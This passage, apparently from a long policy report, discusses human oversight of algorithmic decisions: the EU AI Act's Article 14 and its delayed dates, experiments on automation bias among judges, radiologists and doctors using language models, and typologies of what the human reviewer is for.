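One recruiter may also struggle to do both kinds of checking. When she approves a rejection, she is in the loop for that applicant. When she looks for faults in the tool, she is on the loop for the whole process. Baum and Laux think Article 14 is mainly about this second role, and they warn that giving one person both roles is a problem designers have to address. If the tool marks down 30 people with foreign diplomas among 1,500 rejections, someone who reads one file at a time could easily miss the pattern, but a colleague with a table of average scores by type of diploma would be much more likely to see it.

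### Later dates and a missing standard

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. The July 2026 amendments moved the Annex III date to 2 December 2027 and the product date to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The new dates cover both the provider's and the deployer's duties, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so the supermarket might be able to keep using an older tool for years.

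The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. It doesn't change the wording of Article 14 or the requirement that overseers be competent and trained, but it weakens a more general duty. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and they now have to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small firms. From December 2027, a recruiter who oversees a high-risk tool will still need proper training, but a colleague who uses an ordinary chatbot may get less.

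The standard on oversight matters because the Act describes abilities without explaining how to build or test them. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, identifies the relevant standard as prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft) in its *Human oversight guideline*, and listed it as under development on 10 December 2025. Until the EU accepts a final version, each provider has to work out and defend its own reading of phrases such as "properly understand".

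The Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it said that further guidance was still in preparation. Its website has a short summary of Article 14, with a warning that the summary isn't legally binding.

### What the data protection supervisor adds

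The EDPS guidance is more detailed, though it explicitly avoids legal interpretation and covers automated decisions in general. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

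Article 14 deals with the first two conditions, and Article 26 adds authority, which helps with the third. Neither article mentions intentions, which seems a serious gap in the hiring case because the recruiter works for the company that wants to fill its vacancies cheaply. The EDPS cites an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals reviewing hiring and lending recommendations tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

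A law can restrict speed targets more easily than it can require good intentions. The Act doesn't explicitly restrict such targets, although a regulator could argue that a recruiter whose bonus depends on speed lacks the "necessary support".

The guidance also covers software that only makes recommendations. If people rely heavily on it, the EDPS wants the organisation to oversee it as if it made the decisions itself. The supermarket would then have to plan for the recruiter usually agreeing with the score.

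### Whether awareness helps

The second ability in Article 14, staying aware of automation bias, has attracted particular criticism. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strongest objection, that the Act relies on oversight without any evidence that it works. That is too strong, since people do catch some mistakes. In Skitka and colleagues' 1999 experiment, students caught more than half of the events their computer aid missed.

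The narrower criticism is harder to answer. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but lawmakers didn't show that awareness reduces it. The students in Skitka's experiment knew the gauges were always right, yet they usually followed the aid when it contradicted the gauges. Nobody had taught them about automation bias, so the experiment doesn't directly test what the Act requires. But it suggests that people can know a machine is fallible and still follow it when it is wrong.

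Awareness is also hard to inspect. An authority can check that the supermarket's training included a slide about automation bias, but not whether the recruiter was still alert to that bias at the 900th application. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object more generally that regulations seem to be written as if people already have the awareness and judgment that oversight requires. They want schools, universities and employers to teach these skills throughout people's lives. Their paper is theoretical, so it offers no evidence that such teaching would help people catch more errors.

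Defenders of the Act can reply that awareness is one item in a list, and that Article 14 begins with the design of the system. High-risk systems must have suitable interfaces, and a good interface could reduce the bias without relying on the recruiter's memory. For example, the hiring tool could hide its score until she has recorded her own opinion, or include a few test applications with known answers and show her which mistakes she missed. The EDPS supports this approach. It wants interfaces that encourage critical thinking, and it considers it insufficient for operators to know a system's limits without safeguards that keep the system within them. Oversight is also meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, so the recruiter shouldn't be the only protection against a bad tool.

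The reply is right about the structure of the law, but Article 14 doesn't require any of these particular features. A provider could add an on-screen warning not to rely too much on the score, and claim that this enables users to remain aware. Whether that is enough depends on what it means for people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", a word the Act doesn't define. If it means achieving results, the provider should have to show that ordinary recruiters catch a reasonable share of the tool's mistakes. If it only means having the right buttons and information, a tool could comply even if its users never caught a mistake. The article's stated aim of reducing risk supports the first reading, while the list of things overseers must be "enabled" to do supports the second. The standard could largely settle the matter in practice by requiring providers to test their systems with the kind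 of people who will oversee them.

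## Experiments on human review of algorithmic advice, from 2019

Reviewers add mistakes as well as catching them, so a test of oversight has to count both. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which removes 120 and leaves 180. The reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 194 new errors. After the review 374 decisions are wrong, 74 more than without it. (These numbers are invented.)

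A 2% slip rate sounds careful, but this system makes 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so there is far more to spoil than to fix. If the system makes E errors in N decisions, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × E > s × (N − E)

In the example, s would have to be below about 1.2%. With a system that made 2,000 errors, the same reviewer would remove 800 and add 160. If engineers improved the system until it made only 100 errors, the reviewer would remove 40 and add 198. A reviewer can therefore go from very useful to harmful simply because the system got better.

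Applying the formula requires the right answer for every case, including those the reviewer left unchanged. The number of overrides can't replace those answers. This reviewer changed 314 decisions but improved only 120 of them. The kind of error matters too. If the reviewer corrected 120 wrongful refusals of benefits but introduced 194 payments to people who didn't qualify, an office might still want the review, provided it considered a wrongful refusal more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

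To find out whether combining a person with an algorithm is worthwhile, researchers need results for the algorithm alone, the person alone, and both together. Offices rarely collect all three, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with cases whose outcomes are already known.

### Predicting who will miss court

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. A judge then decides whether to release the defendant. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) simulated this with 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and predicted each defendant's risk. A randomly chosen group also saw an algorithm's prediction.

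Each prediction scored 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted risk and o is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms scored 0.91. False positives in the table are defendants who kept to the terms but whose predicted risk was above the 50% threshold.

| Who predicted | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
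| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The advice improved participants' predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it. Ten participants said they had copied it, and they averaged 0.81. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm had been on their 25 cases, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than participants' unaided one, it influenced them 26% more strongly if the defendant was black.

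The design made it hard for participants to improve on the algorithm's predictions, because they saw only the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge can also hear from a lawyer, for example, that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital. Green and Chen warned against assuming that judges would behave like their participants.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions, either. An official deciding on a government loan has to weigh the risk of default against the benefit to the applicant. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether risk scores change how people weigh the two. They found that the scores made participants more reluctant to take risks with loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Measuring only the accuracy of the predictions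 would not have revealed this effect.

### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

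People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). A vendor can therefore cite the first result to claim that its tool helps doctors, while a critic can cite the second to claim that doctors worsen the tool's results.

The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows this pattern across different tasks, with the same design and AI accuracy.

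| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. The error rates are consistent with this, since someone barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot reliably identify the 27% that the AI got wrong.

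The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because an office may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The experiments also varied enormously, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation. In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain is too uncertain to rely on. Most of the experiments also predate the language models now in use. If the pattern holds, better models will increase the number of tasks in which a person's final say lowers accuracy.

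### Volunteers and professionals

Many of these participants were online volunteers, and trained people might do better. Two experiments with the same task allow a comparison.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to study the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the rounds with AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the switching rate combines good and bad changes of mind, and the estimate for those with the most background is based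 on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In 2025 the researchers gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public group.

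West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the experiment can't show that this made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. Guessing would give 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking a hint, so it is a stretch to call that bias. (The gap between the groups did remain after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.)

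Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure probably overstates people's distrust. They describe it as covering rounds where the AI contradicted the participant, and they count 516 of them. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 rounds with advice, nearly the same number. The 45% figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

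Wrong advice can mislead even expert reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the supposed AI was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Experience clearly helped, but a hospital that relied on its senior staff to catch the machine's errors would still miss about half of them.

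*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 people in Italy and Germany who had experience in human resources or banking. Some received hiring or lending recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated by gender. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The data protection supervisor drew on this experiment when warning about reviewers who put their company's interests first, a motive that emerged in follow-up interviews and workshops.

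Online volunteers are good for comparing two designs, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them and assign them at random. If one screen leads volunteers to copy more wrong answers than another, that is a reason to test both on professionals. The error rates don't carry over to professionals, because volunteers lack professional knowledge and don't have a backlog, a boss or a career to protect. They also had little money at stake in Green and Chen's first experiment, where the worst possible prediction cost the participant eight cents.

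Experiments also tend to make errors unrealistically common. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong half the time, whereas the system in the invented example was wrong in 3% of cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who does well in a laboratory could therefore do considerably worse at work if the system is rarely wrong.

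### Doctors with language models

Language models complicate review because they give fluent reasons that can sound equally good whether or not the answer is right. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The gap between the model alone and the doctors without it was much larger than in Green and Chen's experiment, but access to the model barely raised the doctors' scores.

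A more structured arrangement did better in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), for which Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a language model diagnose each case separately. The model then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Unlike a chat window, such a summary shows a busy doctor where to look. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those who used conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference from the combined scores was not statistically significant. The cases differed from those in the 2024 trial, so the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable.

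*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model is wrong, which neither of the trials above was designed to show. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the advice. The training wasn't enough to stop the mistakes from lowering scores, though without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped somewhat.

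### Which remedies worked

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* offers the most direct comparison of remedies. In March 2019, 1,156 people predicted the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants saw no advice and some saw a plain prediction. The rest got one of four variations: a form already filled in with the algorithm's answer, advice that appeared only after they had recorded their own prediction, an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the risk, or immediate feedback on the actual outcome of each case.

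Delayed advice gave the most accurate predictions for both defendants and loans. Immediate feedback was the only variation that didn't reliably improve on having no advice. This is surprising, since people usually learn by practicing with known results. None of the variations enabled participants to judge the algorithm's accuracy or adjust their reliance on it to match, and none removed the racial bias in how they used it.

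**Delayed advice** has had mixed results with professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Reviewers who agree less often correct a larger share of the AI's errors but also overturn a larger share of its correct decisions, so delay can help or hurt depending on how good the AI is. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference. Delay also preserves a record of the person's independent opinion, which makes it much easier to measure whether the review has any effect.

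Explanations of AI advice are less well supported by evidence than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Links to sources and self-contradictory explanations both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

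A source lets the reader check an answer, whereas an explanation may only make it more persuasive. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a similar idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A hiring tool might have the same effect if it highlights the line of a CV behind a low score, but probably not if it lists "relevant experience: −12 points".

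Another option is to give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested software trained to predict when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the participant, and to offer advice only then. People predicted defendants' behaviour better with this selective advice than when the algorithm advised them every time. The method needs good data on when a particular person makes mistakes, which an employer may not have and employees may not want collected.

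**Planted errors** could be used at work as well as in experiments. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they miss one. If an insurer slipped 100 wrong recommendations into a reviewer's queue and the reviewer caught 30, the insurer would have an estimate of c. To estimate s, it would also need to include some recommendations it knows are correct. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help with the problem Wolfe found. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and the insurer has to remove every planted error that the reviewer misses before it reaches a patient.

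### Judges and caseworkers at work

In Green and Chen's first experiment, people gave the algorithm's prediction somewhat more weight than their own judgment. Judges in Kentucky behaved quite differently after the state began requiring them, in 2011, to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. According to research that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share whom judges released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Much of the difference may be due to publicity, because newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, but nobody reports on detained defendants who would have behaved well if released.

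In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a court's average hides a few judges whose overrides improve decisions. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

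Human judgement fared better in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, compared cases in which a judge did and didn't receive a risk assessment. The assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The trial covered only one court, but it is a reason not to assume that an algorithm always makes better decisions than the person it advises.

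A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of human review. Child welfare workers there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, the fault caused the software to show some of them the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault. But unlike Green and Chen's volunteers, they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to check the score against.

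Dividing the work between software and people in advance has shown its clearest benefit in medicine. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that this method found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

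Even a good division of work may not stay good if reviewers lose skill, as Bainbridge, and Mitchell and colleagues, warned. A 20-minute online experiment couldn't detect such a loss, but there is some evidence of it from colonoscopy, where software can point out possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. In examinations without it, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the drop.

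## What the human is there for: classifications of roles, from 2022

### Green's survey

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who had run the experiments on defendants and loans with Yiling Chen, collected more than forty policies that call for a person to oversee software used in government decisions. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials have discretion to disregard the software, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. In 2022 Colorado chose the last approach, which is the strictest, for government decisions that rely on facial recognition and have legal effects on people. Trained reviewers must have the authority to change those decisions.

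Green argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed tools. Suppose critics find that a fraud detection program accuses too many innocent people. The agency replies that an official makes every final decision, and keeps using the program. The official usually agrees with the program, and when an accusation is found to be wrong, it bears the official's signature. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary of Green's account, this protects both the agency and the vendor from accountability.

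A Wisconsin court case fits the argument fairly well. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It called the score "merely one tool" that judges could follow or reject in part, and it required a written warning about the score's limits. A score that set sentences by itself would have been much harder to defend. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested that kind of warning in an experiment and found that it had only limited effects.

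Michigan offers evidence for both sides. Its unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS, which, with no person involved, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and then began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that the reviewers caught many errors. Still, if 44% of accusations are wrong even after review, the agency shouldn't be using the method at all, and Green objects that a reviewer makes such a method look acceptable. To settle a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

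Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that software is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the software only if the public approved.

There are several objections to this. The agency that wants the software would probably produce much of the evidence, and a short trial may be a poor guide to how staff behave a year later. During the review, people remain subject to the old process, which may be worse. Public approval is also weak protection for unpopular groups, such as people suspected of benefit fraud. Most of these are reasons to have outsiders run and repeat the trials, not to skip them. It is harder to answer someone who wants a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant may want a person to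 hear them out even if that person is no more accurate than the software, and a trial of error rates can't settle whether they are entitled to that.

### How law adds people and removes them

Crootof and colleagues address this wider question of what the person is for, but they start with the laws that already put people into automated decisions or keep them out. They use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, even someone with no real influence. Their definition therefore includes many people usually described as "on the loop".

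Some laws require a person without mentioning software. Two international conventions on road traffic, from 1949 and 1968, require every moving vehicle to have a driver. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when a program recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it.

Other laws merely make it worthwhile to include a person. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises American doctors can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it lets them examine the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's developers worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified. The exemption depends on what the designer intends, so a program can keep it even if busy doctors never examine the basis for its advice.

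Liability can have the same effect. If a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis from a computer, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer, which gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to doctors. IDx-DR, by contrast, makes diagnoses by itself and is covered by malpractice insurance. Including a person can also protect a government decision from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that secret software for scoring their performance violated their right to due process. That argument is harder to make when an official has also considered the case.

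Law can also push people out of the loop, often by not requiring them to be there. Trading algorithms act within millionths of a second, and no rule makes them wait for a person. Automated systems flagged 5.7 million of the roughly 6.1 million videos YouTube removed in the first three months of 2020. Sometimes involving a person would add legal duties. The US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the communications it collected, on the theory that a computer's reading of them wasn't a "search" under the Constitution. Malpractice law could also start to discourage doctors from using their own judgment. If diagnostic software became so good that courts expected doctors to follow it, a doctor who overrode it would take a legal risk.

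In 2023 the three scholars knew of no law that banned people outright from taking part in a decision. The nearest precedents were mandatory sentencing rules and fixed tables of compensation for workplace injuries, which limit discretion. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed such bans where a person would add errors or bias. The idea is plausible, given how often people made an accurate AI's results worse in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

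### The MABA-MABA trap

Regulators who deliberately add a person to a system often reason much as users of Fitts's list did. They assume that because machines are fast and consistent and people understand context, a system with both should have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the MABA-MABA trap. A person and a machine together form a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone. The person's slowness may cancel out the machine's speed, or the machine may work too fast for the person to consider the context.

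Suppose a self-driving car follows a motorway well but can't identify debris in the road. People are better at improvising, so a regulator requires the car to hand over control when it meets debris. But the driver has been doing nothing for an hour and now has a second to work out what's happening. American investigators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact. Crootof and colleagues suggest Tesla may have wanted the driver to take the blame. The timing alone doesn't prove that, but it shows that these handovers were useless as a safety measure.

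During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor's core. An instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core, but the accident at first looked like a human mistake. Boeing blamed the pilots after two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated part of the flight controls. They also found that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS, which left pilots with inadequate training materials. In both cases, people were supposed to protect against a technical fault but lacked the information they needed to recognise one.

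Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone, as they did at identifying birds. A regulator can't infer from a list of what each is good at that a combination will do this.

### Nine purposes

Anyone designing or testing a combination of person and machine must decide what the person is there to achieve. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, including some they dislike. Their discussion of what the person needs mainly covers correction, justification and accountability. The other entries in the last column follow from the purpose. The example of a stand-in is invented.

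| Purpose | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a transfusion, because the patient refuses blood on religious grounds | The facts of the case and power to change the result |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot fails | Skill, time and working controls |
| Justification | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence | An understanding of the reasons, but not necessarily power to change the result |
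| Dignity | A judge passes sentence even though software might predict reoffending better | Enough time to treat the defendant as an individual |
| Accountability | A doctor answers for a diagnosis that software suggested | Authority, information and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | An agency answers complaints about its software by announcing a human reviewer | To be there |
| Friction | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade | Power to hold things up |
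| "Warm body" | A lorry driver stays in an automated lorry to keep the job | A job |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software and explains the result | Knowledge of both the client and the software |

Correction covers three tasks. A reviewer may look for plain mistakes, like those in Michigan, for answers that are right in general but wrong for a particular person, or for bias. Concern about bias may be one reason lawmakers in Colorado and the EU wanted people to check face matches. A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. The volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment, for example, predicted better with the algorithm's help but used its advice in a racially biased way.

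Justification is easy to fake, because people can give reasons for a result they don't understand. In a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered much more. An organisation could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate by having a person announce it. French administrative law tries to prevent this by requiring officials to be able to explain how the algorithm reached its result.

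The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, being judged by a machine on a serious matter is degrading, and a human decision-maker makes it less degrading just by being human. In the weak version, the human helps by doing something useful, such as listening to the person's circumstances or letting them contest the result. The weak version is more convincing because being human can't be enough. An official who refuses a claim without opening the file also treats the claimant as an object.

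Accountability depends even more on what the person can do. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis if the doctor had the power, information, judgement and time to reach a different one. Otherwise the doctor is what Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many people now in the loop are stand-ins, whose presence mainly shows that somebody has done something about automation.

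### When purposes conflict

A person assigned to slow a system down may be unable to correct its errors quickly enough. If regulators wanted to slow down high-speed trading, they could require a person to approve each trade. But if a trading program started to buy wildly, someone would have to stop it within seconds, and a trader with a queue of approvals would struggle to do that. Since a sudden crash in 2010, financial markets have used automatic controls that halt trading when algorithms behave strangely.

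A designer can sometimes combine delay and speed by slowing down only the harmful action. A benefits office could make every refusal wait five days for a clerk's approval, but let the clerk restore a wrongly stopped payment at once. This doesn't work when delay and haste both do harm, as with a decision about whether to take a child away from a family.

Accountability can also get in the way of correction. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult a risk score before they prescribe or supply drugs such as opioids. The company behind one such score, NarxCare, insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers worry that it treats cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, and that it is biased against women. A doctor who knows the patient could correct such a mistake, but risks prosecution for overprescribing by prescribing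 to someone with a high score. The doctor's safest choice is therefore often to follow the score.

Professions tend to defend their jobs by arguing that people catch errors. Crootof and colleagues don't object to protecting jobs, but they want anyone with that aim to be open about it, because protecting jobs and reducing errors call for different measures. In lorries, for example, better software could reduce errors without keeping any drivers at the wheel. A driver kept on only to protect the job might even cause accidents that an automated lorry would avoid.

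They therefore want lawmakers to state the human's purpose, or to make the companies that design and use these systems state it. A company that defended its answer well might face less scrutiny, while one that refused to answer or misled the regulator could be fined. They doubt that any company would admit to employing a driver to take the blame, and they are surely right. But a regulator can still compare the stated purpose with the person's actual powers. If a company says its reviewers correct errors but doesn't let them change results, the statement is false, whatever the company intended.

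### Trains, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators deal with the person and the machine as one system, and give three American examples.

The railway rules are the most detailed. Some of them cover positive train control, which stops a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator "in the loop" (actively involved) for at least 30 minutes at a time. The system must show the operator what it is doing and why, and give enough warning before the operator has to act. Urgent information must go in the centre of the operator's view, and a display may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens on the railway.

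The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts less in its formal rules. After the Three Mile Island accident, it began requiring certain applicants for reactor permits to design control rooms according to "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The details are in 563 pages of separate guidelines, which cover alarms, displays and workstations.

The FDA leaves the most to the designer. Manufacturers of some devices, such as machines that compress the chest during resuscitation, must test whether the design and labelling let the intended users operate the device effectively. In its guidance, the agency asks for a logical and intuitive interface but does not specify colours or positions, probably because medical devices are used in more varied places than train controls. A nurse may have to read the screen in a dark room, or a paramedic in a moving ambulance.

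Each of these agencies knows that the person is there mainly to keep people safe. They also have expert staff and regulate machines that can kill, so their methods may cost too much for less dangerous systems. Crootof and colleagues call the three examples successful because of what the rules contain, and don't compare accident rates before and after. The FDA's approach looks the easiest to copy. A regulator could reasonably ask the supplier of a benefits system to show that ordinary clerks with an ordinary workload catch a fair share of known errors, whereas few people would want a law about the colours on the clerks' screens.

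### The person as an oracle

A stated purpose still leaves open how much of the decision the person makes. To express this, Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult. If x is the case and f(…) is the person's answer to a question, the three arrangements from their route-planner example look like this:

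- **Trivial monitoring:** the output is g(x), whoever the person is, or nothing if the person stops the machine.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine works out a question q(x), and the person's answer, f(q(x)), is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks q₁(x) and gets the answer a₁, then asks q₂(x, a₁), and so on, with no limit fixed in advance.

Computer scientists call the second a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. The third lets the same person help solve more kinds of problem, because the machine can repeatedly request the input it needs. But Chiodo and colleagues think it makes legal responsibility less clear.

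The mathematics leaves out what people find easy or hard. In this theory, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is much the same as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, even though a person who can answer 20 questions can't read a list that long.

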